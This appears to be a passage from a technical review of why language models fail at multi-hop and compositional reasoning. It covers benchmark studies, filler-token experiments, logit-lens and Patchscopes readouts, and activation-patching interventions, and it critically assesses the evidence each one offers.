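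Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to remove this effect with a double-gate protocol. They built 390 questions from 79 facts about historical events. Each question requires between 2 and 11 facts, and they call this number the depth. In some questions the model has to put events in order, and in others it has to identify which event happened after a given date or within an interval. A question passes the first gate if the model gets every required fact right in all its paraphrases. It passes the second if the model also answers each sub-question correctly on its own. The residual composition failure rate is the share of questions passing both gates that the model still gets wrong when it has to combine the facts.

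The paraphrase gate removed 15 to 44 percent of the questions that would have passed on their sub-questions alone. Yet it lowered each model's overall failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable facts seem to explain only a small part of the gap. The gate can miss unreliable facts, because a model that states each fact correctly for 95 percent of phrasings will often pass it, but would still fail a third of questions that require eight facts.

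Three models without instruction training gave stable answers to fewer than 15 percent of the fact questions, so almost none of their combined questions passed the gates. The four main models that passed had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three of them were about equally reliable on the facts, at 88 to 90 percent, but had different failure rates at depth 2: Qwen3-8B failed none of 17 questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12 percent of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 47 percent of 19. By depth 6, all four models failed at least two thirds of the questions.

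The table gives the failure rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percent, including after further training that rewarded it for correct answers to combined questions.

| Condition | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 12.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| Told to reason step by step | 12.5 | 39.3 | 68.8 | 55.6 |
| Trained on depths 2 and 4 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
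| Trained on depths 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 36.0 |

Training barely changed how reliably the model knew the individual facts, so the improvement must have come from something else. But the model may not have learned a general ability to combine facts. The number of training prompts equals the number of benchmark questions at the trained depths, which suggests that the model was trained on the same questions it was later tested on. That would explain why training on depths 2 and 4 helped so little at depth 8.

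The rise in failures from depth 2 to depth 4 also doesn't measure the effect of depth alone, because the questions at depth 2 only compare events more than 50 years apart, and the other kinds of question start at depth 4. The kind of question matters at least as much as the number of facts involved. At depth 4, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5 percent of questions about what happened after a given event and 92.9 percent of those asking it to rank events.

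Scoring is a more serious problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and a team member checked 225 of its decisions. Gemini had accepted only 57 percent of the answers that the checker considered correct, and only 24 percent of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, so these percentages can't be used to correct the results, but they suggest that the true failure rates are lower than reported.

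Yu, Xing and colleagues also reviewed 251 failures from two companion tests, one with shorter questions and one that included scientific facts. They classed 28 percent as scoring or format artefacts, in which the reasoning was largely correct, and the rest as real failures to combine facts. The largest group of real failures (88 cases) involved events placed in the wrong order or on the wrong side of a boundary.

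Their examples suggest that 28 percent is too low. One question was what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3-8B named Yuri Gagarin's flight, which is correct, but the answer key had the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the review lists the answer as a real failure. Another question was about an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb, and the answer key had the French Revolution, which came before both. The main benchmark may have the same problem, since the paper's sample question about an interval at depth 4 has two correct options.

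The wording of the prompt also affected the results here. Yu, Xing and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same 122 questions in three formats, after it had shown that it knew the facts. It got 26.2 percent right when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning, 19.7 percent when it asked for only an answer in tags, and 15.6 percent when it asked for plain text. The model gave the same answer in all three formats to only 24 questions. Much of the difference came from the model declining to answer, which it did for 3.3 percent of questions in the first format and 45.9 percent in the last. Changing the format without changing the problem can therefore affect whether a model tries to combine facts it knows and whether it succeeds.

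### Counting steps in clinical questions

Counting the steps a question requires is easier than testing every part, and researchers can do it for commercial models too. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) sorted 301 clinician-written questions about patient records by the number of reasoning steps, or hops, each required. A one-hop question asks for a single fact, such as the patient's allergies. A four-hop question asks for a synthesis, such as a summary of all specialist consultations with their unresolved recommendations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

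| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 34.2 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 23.5 |

Basu attributes the decline to the difficulty of combining facts, but the experiment can't establish this because it didn't test each fact separately. The models failed more than 60 percent of the one-hop questions, which require no combining. Claude got 30.6 percent of one-hop questions right, so if a two-hop question were two independent one-hop questions, Claude would get about 9 percent right (0.306²) instead of 28. The number of hops therefore doesn't correspond to a number of independent parts.

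Missing information may explain some of the errors. The prompts contained only the first 8,000 characters of each processed record, and without extended thinking, Claude made an omission error, such as declining to answer, on 72.5 percent of the four-hop questions. To test this, Basu gave Claude four times as much of each record, and accuracy still fell from 30.6 percent on one-hop questions to 14.7 percent on four-hop questions. But a long summary is also harder to match against a clinician's reference answer than an allergy list is.

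Extended thinking, which lets Claude reason in writing before it answers, did not significantly reduce the decline. The model wrote an average of only 70 to 136 tokens out of an allowed 3,000. A larger allowance and an explicit four-step prompt didn't significantly reduce the decline either. The results show that questions with more steps are harder for these models, but not how often the models had every part and failed to combine them.

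### What changes when a model writes out its steps

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. The model corrected 23 of 32 failures, including between 70 and 75 percent at each of depths 4, 6 and 8. The failure rate at depth 8 fell from 92.3 to 23.1 percent. The standard prompt had already asked for one to four sentences of reasoning, so the experiment compares short and long written reasoning, not written and latent reasoning.

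Yu, Xing and colleagues infer that most failures come from too little computation while the model generates its answer, not from missing facts. Ruling out missing facts is well supported, because nobody gave the model any new ones. The claim about computation is less certain, because each token the model writes adds both another pass through the layers and more text to the prompt for every later token. Once the model has written down the dates of four events, ranking them is a different task from answering the original question. The model has in effect reworded the problem, and the new wording may explain the improvement.

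One way to separate these effects is to add tokens that contain none of the reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) added the numbers from 1 to 300 after questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17 to 31 percent on two-hop questions.

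To make shortcuts unlikely, Greenblatt chained largely unrelated facts and gave each type of question so many possible answers that guessing the most common one would succeed less than 5 percent of the time. He also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may recognize as Andrew Johnson without a separate step. The Gemini results are slightly less reliable than the others because the developer does not let users turn reasoning off. Greenblatt rejected any response with visible reasoning and estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

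The gain from counting supports the explanation that these models need more computation. The count often contained the intermediate answers, but nothing marked them, and repeating the question worked about as well. The test doesn't fully rule out the surface explanation, because the extra tokens still change the prompt. The test also limits one version of the internal explanation. Tokens supplied by the experimenter give the network more positions to compute at, but unlike tokens written by the model, they don't lengthen the longest chain of layers. Something other than the number of layers must therefore have limited the models.

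Filler tokens close only part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of the single facts right and over 95 percent of the two-hop questions when it could reason in writing, but it scored below Opus 4's 31 percent when it had to answer immediately. Written content clearly helps in ways that extra positions do not. But *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol at answering such questions immediately.

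A model can write correct steps and still give a wrong answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, tested this with logical operators, which are rules that turn two true-or-false values into one. They gave some operators invented names, put the full definition in every prompt, and asked models to apply an operator up to ten times in a row. The models needed no outside knowledge, so a missing fact could not cause an error.

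GPT-4o did worse on some short problems than on long ones. In one test with an operator called TARN, which gives "true" only when both inputs are false, it got 33 percent of two-step problems and 100 percent of five-step problems right. It answered the two-step problems in an average of eight tokens but wrote out its work for the longer ones. When prompted to show its steps, it got all the two-step problems right too.

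Claude Sonnet 4 made a different kind of error. It gave 31 wrong answers on 450 seven-step problems, and in all 31 it had written every step correctly. The last step came out as "true", but the model then gave "false" as its answer. The same thing happened in 17 of 19 errors on problems that mixed several operators. When Rao and colleagues showed Claude its own steps in a new conversation and asked for the value of the last one, it answered correctly every time.

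In these errors, the intermediate answers were correct and already in the text, so the cause wasn't missing facts or a bridge entity that formed too late. Rao and colleagues attribute the errors to how the model generates its final answer. Claude's accuracy recovered at eight steps, and GPT-4o and o3-mini made almost no errors at any length from three steps up, so the problem isn't a general limit on long problems.

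The prompt may have contributed to the errors. It instructed Claude to answer with only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote out its steps anyway. In a second set of 300 problems, a prompt that required each step and ended with a line for the final answer reduced the errors from 34 to none. Claude's steps had already been right, so the improvement may have come from the final line, or from removing the conflict between the instruction and what Claude was doing. Rao and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so their experiment doesn't show which one prevented the errors.

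## Reading intermediate answers from a model's layers

When a model answers a two-hop question without writing out its steps, a reader can't check which step went wrong. The only traces of the intermediate answer are in the model's hidden states, and researchers need a readout method to find them. Most work on two-hop errors uses the logit lens or Patchscopes.

### How the logit lens and Patchscopes work

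The logit lens, which reads a hidden state as if it came from the last layer, dates from 2020. If h is the hidden state, the reading is

p = softmax(norm(h) · W)

Here norm is the rescaling that the network applies before its output step, and W is the output matrix, which has one column of learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by W gives every token a score. Softmax turns a score s into a probability by dividing e^s by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' scores. For the Imagine prompt, a researcher would do this calculation for the hidden state above "is" at each layer and note where, if anywhere, "John" becomes likely.

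This can work because hidden states are running sums. The final state is the state at layer 20 plus everything the layers above it add, and the lens leaves those additions out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that leaving them out can badly distort the reading. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had read at that position.

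Even readings that looked sensible were biased towards certain tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits, while the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. Part of the reason is that a network may represent the same thing differently at different layers. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a correction for each layer, which replaces h with Ah + b, where A and b are learned. This "tuned lens" predicts the model's output much better. It may be less suitable for finding a bridge entity, though, because the correction is trained to predict the final output, where the bridge entity normally doesn't appear.

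Both lenses also read one token at a time, but many names are several tokens long. "United States" and "United Kingdom" begin with the same token, so the first token alone doesn't distinguish them.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to describe a hidden state in words. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt and saves the hidden state of interest. The experimenter then runs a second prompt, which typically gives a few descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder "x" for the model to describe. The experimenter replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, and the model continues the text. If the saved state comes from a different model, a learned function may have to convert it first.

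Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state of the last token in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B and inserted each state back into the model to get a description. From the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 4 it described a royal title, from layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and from layer 6 Diana herself. The early layers evidently connect "Wales" with more and more of the words before it.

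The logit lens is the special case in which the experimenter inserts the state at the last layer, where nothing is left to compute. In other versions, the rest of the second run can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the state above "Imagine" at layer 5 represents only "the performer of Imagine". After the transfer, the remaining layers might retrieve John Lennon, and the model would describe him even though the original run had not retrieved him by layer 5. An entity may therefore first become readable at an earlier layer than the one where the model retrieved it.

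A correct description may also add nothing to what can be inferred from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this on six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). With Llama 3, Patchscopes produced the right answer in 38 percent of cases, even though an answer counted if it appeared after insertion at any layer. The same model got 64 percent right when it read the original text and the question. In another test, the describing model filled in facts that it knew but the inspected model did not. This second problem matters less for two-hop studies that use one model in both roles.

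### Sorting two-hop errors by what the layers contain

*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to explain individual errors with a readout. It studied two small models, LLaMA 2 7B and OpenAlpaca 3B, on questions for which the models knew both facts. It sorted LLaMA 2's errors on 200 two-hop questions into distortion, incomplete reasoning and two forms of hasty answer. These four categories cover only 77 percent of the errors.

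For each group, they took logit-lens readings at the last token of one example and compared them with readings for the second half of the question alone, which describes the bridge entity (for instance, "the home country of association football").

| Error | Share | Question | Bridge entity | Right answer | Model's answer | Bridge entity in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 15% | Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | Donna Summer | United States | United Kingdom or Italy | Never appears |
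| Incomplete reasoning | 36% | Head of state of the country where ORLAN is a citizen | France | Emmanuel Macron | France | Appears in the middle layers, but too weakly |
| Hasty answer I (near miss) | 14% | Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | United States | Washington, D.C. | Los Angeles or New York | Appears only at the last layer |
| Hasty answer II (shortcut) | 12% | Home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia | Association football | England | Italy | Appears, but much more weakly than when the prompt names it |

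With only one published example per group, it's unclear how many errors in each group share that example's pattern. Some of the diagnoses depend more on the model's answer than on the lens readings. In the ORLAN question, the model answered with the bridge entity, so it had evidently completed the first hop and failed afterwards. The near miss is the least convincing case. Li and colleagues infer from "Los Angeles" that the model had found the right country and then failed to pick its capital. But the United States appeared in the lens readings only at the last layer, too late to have guided the choice, and the model may simply have associated the song with Los Angeles.

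Their clearest example of a shortcut concerns C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective whose creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. LLaMA 2 completed "The country that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin belongs to is" with France. The right route goes from Dupin to Poe and from Poe to the United States. The model apparently went straight from Dupin to France, as if the words "the creator of" were missing. When the question was in which city Dupin's creator died, the model answered Paris, which fits the same shortcut. (Poe died in Baltimore.)

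The lens evidence for such shortcuts comes from the Chinaglia question. Li and colleagues shortened it to "the home country of Giorgio Chinaglia", leaving out the sport, and looked for "Italy" in the model's layers. The readings closely matched those for the full question, so the model seems to have processed the full question much as it would have without the middle step.

In these errors, the internal reading supports the surface explanation. A name in the prompt activates a strong association, which replaces the missing hop. An experimenter without access to the hidden states could have found much the same thing by shortening the question and checking whether the wrong answer stayed. The lens also shows that the bridge entity was still weakly present in the Chinaglia case, which the model's answer does not reveal.

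### Erasing the bridge entity and editing attention

Li and colleagues also tested whether the readable bridge entity affects the answer. They took the lens's scores for a hidden state, lowered the scores of the bridge entity's tokens to the lowest score in the vocabulary, and calculated the hidden state that would produce the new scores. If v and v* are the scores before and after this change, the new state is

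h* = h + (v* − v) Wᵀ(W Wᵀ)⁻¹

The rest of the network then ran on h* instead of h. Erasing the bridge entity between layers 15 and 20 made the right answer less likely in both models, while erasing randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. The researchers also checked whether the change had directly lowered the answer's own score, and corrected the state where it had.

This intervention is better evidence than a readout alone, but random tokens are a lenient comparison. France is closely related to Emmanuel Macron, so erasing it may disturb the answer more than erasing a random token would, even if the model never used France as an intermediate step. Erasing an equally related entity that isn't part of the chain would have been a stricter test. The published effects are also rescaled for each question, so they show which layers matter most but not how much the probability fell.

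To find the part of the network responsible for the failures, Li and colleagues ran the model on each failed question, then on the question's second half with the bridge entity named. They copied the outputs of attention or feed-forward sublayers from the second run into the first, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Copying attention outputs at the last token around layers 18 and 19 helped the right answer most, which roughly agrees with the erasure experiment.

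Their repair method, CREME, makes this kind of transfer permanent by editing the matrix that produces an attention sublayer's output. Let k be the matrix's input at the last token of the failed question, and v its output in the run on the second question, which names the bridge entity. CREME edits the matrix so that k produces v, while changing its outputs for other inputs as little as possible. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, but whoever writes the second question must know the bridge entity.

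Li and colleagues edited LLaMA 2 with the original Dupin sentence. The model then gave Poe's nationality correctly under three other wordings and named Baltimore as the city where he died. The Baltimore answer is more informative because the copied output, which came from a question about Poe's country, might have carried only "United States" and no information about Poe. That would explain the corrected nationality but not the corrected city.

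Most errors in the wider test remained after editing. LLaMA 2's accuracy on reworded versions of the failed questions rose from 6.3 to 18.3 percent, and on other questions that share the same first hop, it rose from 29.9 to 38.3 percent. A more lenient measure, which requires only that the right answer score higher than the wrong one, rose from 59.5 to 87.5 percent on the wording used for the edit but reached only 52.9 percent on rewordings. The edit's effect therefore depended partly on the wording.

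Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to correct reasoning errors without changing the model's weights. For a question such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", they processed the description of the company separately and inserted its last hidden state where the company's name would go. On 46 questions whose parts Vicuna 13B could answer, accuracy rose from 19.6 to 50 percent. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer, while the model had only one attempt in the ordinary run. Li and colleagues later tested the method on LLaMA 2 with a fixed pair of layers, and the share of questions on which the right answer outscored the wrong one fell from 59.5 to 53.0 percent. The original result shows that usable information about the company often existed at some layer, but it doesn't provide a general way to find that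 layer.

### When later answers become readable first

Li and colleagues found that in LLaMA 2, the reading for the bridge entity peaked before the reading for the answer when averaged over all questions. A similar sequence appears in some models trained for experiments. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes one in which the second hop begins at layer 6, where the reading for the second relation starts to fall and the reading for the final answer starts to rise.

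Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the reversed order in longer chains. They recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable at two positions, the last token of the subject ("Imagine" in the running example) and the last token of the prompt. The order was less regular in individual questions than in the averages, even with two hops. The table shows how often the final answer became readable before the first bridge entity in Llama 3 8B, counting only correctly answered questions in which both were readable.

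| Hops | Questions | Answer first | Same layer | Bridge entity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 12.9% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network can retrieve something about the next hop before it has resolved the current one. Facts can become available at a later token because the preceding words make them likely, even if no earlier layer has produced the bridge entity. They compare getting an answer this early to intuition. The comparison is speculative, but the underlying idea is plausible. For example, if the question is about an official language, "English" is a good guess even before the model has identified the country.

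The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it appears in the table. Readings from the lowest layers are noisy, and the output is often a common country or city that happens to be the answer. Liu and colleagues tried to remove these coincidences by keeping only the tenth of the outputs most similar to the question. The reversal remained in Llama 3's four-hop questions, but the average layer for the second bridge entity fell from 5.6 to between 2.5 and 3.3, earlier than the average for the first. The network is unlikely to have derived the second step of a four-step chain that early. The rest of the Patchscopes run may have derived it instead.

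In GPT-J, the final answer did not become readable before the first bridge entity on average at any number of hops. When Liu and colleagues replaced hidden states in a correct run with states from a run with a garbled subject, early layers at the last tokens had a larger effect than the subject position in GPT-J, but a much smaller one in Llama 3. Llama 3 therefore showed the clearer reversal but depended less on the supposed early signal.

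Llama 3 failed 41 percent of two-hop questions and 59 percent of four-hop questions even though it knew every individual fact they required. In the failures, entities from the later hops were less often readable, and the right answer often failed to stand out at the last token, even in the upper layers. The second observation nearly restates the error, because a model that gives a wrong answer has not made the right one most likely. The weaker readings in the lower layers are more informative, but the right and wrong answers belong to different questions, so the failed questions may have been harder.

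### Right answers without a readable intermediate

If errors occur because the intermediate answer is missing, it should be present when the model answers correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this in Llama 3 3B, using only questions for which the model could answer each step correctly. They applied the logit lens across the tokens of the question and measured how high the intermediate answer ranked among all tokens in the vocabulary.

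The results depended on the task. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the antonym of an English word, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. For example, the model seems to pass through "authentic" to get from "bogus" to "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't become readable before the year, although the answers were correct. In 82 percent of individual questions, the intermediate answer was either near the top of the ranking or far down.

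A model's accuracy on a task was only weakly related to how readable the task's intermediate answers were (r² = 0.22). The geometry of the model's token representations predicted readability better. Khandelwal and Pavlick tried to turn the representation of each question's input into that of its answer by adding the same list of numbers for every question in a task. The better this worked, the less often an intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). This relation was weaker when they used a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens (r² = 0.30). They suggest that a model can store some combined relations as if they were single facts.

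The prompts may have encouraged direct answers. Each prompt listed ten pairs of inputs and outputs, such as film titles and years, followed by a new title. It never mentioned a director, whereas "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" states both relations. A missing reading also doesn't prove that the model skipped the step, because it may have represented the director in a form that the lens can't translate.

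Patching supports the distinction to some extent. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a hidden state from a run translating one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run on a different word that was producing Spanish. The Spanish translation of the first word's antonym became more likely, so the state carried the antonym itself and the later layers could use it. Effects were generally smaller on questions without a readable intermediate answer.

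Their comparison of right and wrong answers is the most relevant result for explaining errors. When they pooled all tasks, intermediate answers were clearer in the correct cases, as the missing-hop explanation predicts. But the general difference disappeared when they looked at each task separately, and many wrong answers had a clearly readable intermediate. They attribute the pooled result to data imbalance. If the model does badly on tasks where it tends not to form readable intermediates, those tasks will supply a disproportionate share of the wrong answers and lower their average readability, even if readability is unrelated to correctness within each task. Liu and colleagues separated their questions by number of hops but not by kind of relation, so their comparison may have the same problem.

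### Correct counts that do not reach the answer

Counting letters can also test whether a model has the right information but fails to use it, although the task requires no bridge entity. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". On 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were 1, 2 or 3, most models did little better than random guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1.

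They then trained probes to predict the right count from the hidden state at the last token of the word. At most layers, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on words they had not been trained on. The probes could also recover the right count when the model went on to give a wrong answer. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, probes on Qwen2.5-3B were consistently below 80 percent, so some of the information was lost between the word and the end of the prompt.

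Datta and colleagues argue that the final layers suppress what remains of the right answer. Using the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers per model, they tracked the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the right one. This gap grew sharply towards the final layers. The last layer raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 30 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. They found the same pattern in models with up to 9 billion parameters and in models trained to follow instructions.

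Suppression is only one way to explain these readings. They come only from wrong answers, so the gap has to be positive at the last layer, and it can grow if the wrong answer gains probability even when the right one loses none. Patching gives more direct evidence of suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of one last-layer attention head from a run that favoured the right answer made that answer less likely, so the head was suppressing it. The experiment does not show that this head causes most of the errors.

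The probes also do not prove that the model had counted the letters. A word's hidden state may record which letters its tokens contain without recording how many there are, and a probe can learn to count them.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that models differ in whether they use such a signal when counting items. In the six open models it tested, early layers carry a signal of the count's size that later layers fail to turn into an exact answer. Shifting the signal at every item from the middle layers onwards changed the answer in three models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item's worth of shift, but had no effect in the other three.

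### Why a weak reading may be a consequence of the error

A readout can show that an intermediate answer was available at a particular layer and token, or at least that the network could easily have derived it from there. This is often enough to rule out an explanation. For example, if Lennon is clearly readable at the token "Imagine" in the lower layers of a failed run, an inability to identify the performer does not explain the error. A weak or absent reading is harder to interpret, because the readout may have missed the entity, or the model may have been able to answer without it.

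The softmax function creates a further difficulty because its probabilities must add up to one. Suppose that Poe and France are the only candidates in the Dupin question and that both have a score of 5 at some layer. The lens gives each a probability of 50 percent. If the association with Dupin raises France's score to 8, Poe's probability falls to about 5 percent, even though his score is still 5. A low probability for Poe could therefore mean either that the model failed to retrieve him and fell back on the shortcut, or that the shortcut had already raised France's score and so lowered Poe's probability.

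Comparing raw scores would remove this effect of the softmax, but only an intervention can test whether Poe's absence caused the answer.

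## Changing hidden states to see whether the answer changes

An intervention changes part of a model's computation while the prompt stays the same, so a different answer can't be due to the question's wording, length or difficulty. Researchers have used interventions to test two explanations of two-hop errors and one explanation of errors in written reasoning.

### Patching, knockout and ablation

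In activation patching, experimenters usually compare a clean run, in which the model answers correctly, with a corrupted run, in which a changed word or added noise makes it fail. Copying a state from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether that state is enough to restore the correct answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the answer depends on that state. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two positions both encode John Lennon, restoring either one may be enough to recover the answer, but corrupting only one may not change it.

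The difference between the clean and corrupted runs determines what a patch tests. Liu and colleagues garbled the subject of the question, which can disturb every later hop. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used a separate corrupted run for each hop, so each patch tested information about one intermediate answer.

Attention knockout stops information from passing from one token position to a later one through attention at a given layer. It sets the attention score for that pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. Information can still pass between the two positions at other layers, so experimenters often block several neighbouring layers at once.

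Head ablation, sometimes called knockout, sets the output of a single attention head to zero. The head was promoting any token that becomes less likely as a result, and suppressing any that becomes more likely.

### Does the bridge entity come too late?

In the best-known use of these methods on two-hop errors, Biran and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each query joined a fact leading to a well-documented entity, called the bridge, with a fact leading away from it. After they removed queries that allowed shortcuts, between 70,334 and 74,056 remained for each of the six models. They drew each model's failures from these, along with 172 to 656 queries that the model had answered correctly.

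They proposed that the model fails when its representation of Lennon forms too late for the layers that hold the fact about his marriage. If so, his name should become readable at a later layer in the failures than in the successes. To test this, they used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which his name could be read from the hidden state at "Imagine".

They then tried to make up for the delay with back-patching. They ran the prompt once and saved a hidden state from a higher layer, say layer 20. Then they ran the prompt again and inserted that state at the same token in a lower layer, such as layer 8. The layers in between process that token again, starting from a state that may already represent Lennon. The method needs no second prompt and no knowledge of the bridge entity. They tried it both at "Imagine" and at the last token of the prompt.

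| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable, correct answers | Bridge entity first readable, errors | Errors corrected above "Imagine" | Errors corrected at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
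| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching corrected between 32 and 66 percent of the errors. Biran and colleagues took this as strong support for their hypothesis, but the timing data are mixed. In the failures, the bridge entity became readable an average of three layers later in LLaMA 3 8B and about two layers later in the much deeper LLaMA 3 70B. The delay was negligible in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in the failures. These averages also exclude every question in which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity above "Imagine", including between 22 and 59 percent of the failures.

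If back-patching works by compensating for the delay, it should help most where the delay is longest. Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 3 8B have the same number of layers, but Pythia had no delay and LLaMA 3 8B had the longest of all. Yet back-patching above "Imagine" corrected 66 percent of Pythia's errors and only 39 percent of LLaMA 3 8B's. This comparison doesn't support the hypothesis, but it can't refute it either, because the models differ in many other ways.

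Biran and colleagues also estimated when information from "Imagine" reaches the last token, by combining knockout over seven layers at a time with two kinds of readout. In five of the six models, they detected it earlier in the failures. In LLaMA 3 8B, the average was layer 7.5 for failures and 10.2 for successes, which would mean that in the failures information left "Imagine" before the network had identified Lennon. However, they applied a looser standard to the failures. A knockout had to make a correct answer wrong to count, but if the original answer was already wrong, any change in the generated text counted, and an earlier layer is more likely to pass that test.

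Another of their results is evidence against a simple delay. In 33 to 65 percent of the failures, Patchscopes found the right final answer in the hidden states of the last token. Patchscopes may have computed some of these answers itself. But if many of the readings are accurate, the network often computed the right answer, such as Yoko Ono, and then produced a different one.

### How many errors would any search correct?

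Biran and colleagues counted an error as corrected if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs for each token, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. With this many attempts, some will succeed by luck. If each pair had an independent chance p of producing the right answer for no particular reason, the chance that at least one of N pairs would do so is

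1 − (1 − p)^N

For N = 496 and p = 0.001, the chance of at least one lucky success is already 39 percent. The formula overstates this chance because neighbouring pairs of layers give similar results, which makes the real number of independent attempts much smaller. But p may also be well above 0.001. The model stores both facts, and "Yoko Ono" may be a close second in many failures, so that even a small disturbance would make it the top answer.

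The same rule explains why back-patching left 100 percent of the correct answers correct. An answer counted as preserved if it stayed correct for at least one pair of layers. Moving a state down by a single layer often changes very little, so the 100 percent figure doesn't show that back-patching is harmless.

Biran and colleagues reported no success rate for an equally large search that was not guided by a hypothesis. The nearest comparison is *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025), which searched for a better sequence of layers for each question by skipping or repeating layers. With access to the right answer, the search corrected more than 60 percent of errors on science questions and mathematics problems, most of which have no bridge entity that the model could identify too late.

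Their results for separate kinds of change are even more relevant. On the easiest level of a mathematics test, Llama 3 8B got 13.4 percent of the problems right. Repeating layers, which resembles back-patching except that it reprocesses every token, raised this to 33.4 percent. Skipping layers raised it to 39.8 percent. In other words, repetition corrected 23 percent of the errors and skipping corrected 30 percent. By the reasoning behind back-patching, one would have to conclude that many of these errors happened because the model had too many layers. (In the version of the model trained to follow instructions, repetition worked better than skipping on the hardest problems.)

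In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) measured how many such corrections hold up in a second test. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model visual puzzles in text form, each with four possible answers, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model chose correctly under three different orderings of the options. A search over layer orders appeared to correct 82 of the 181 puzzles that the model had failed. When they tested the same layer orders on three new orderings of the options, only 38 corrections remained, so more than half had been luck.

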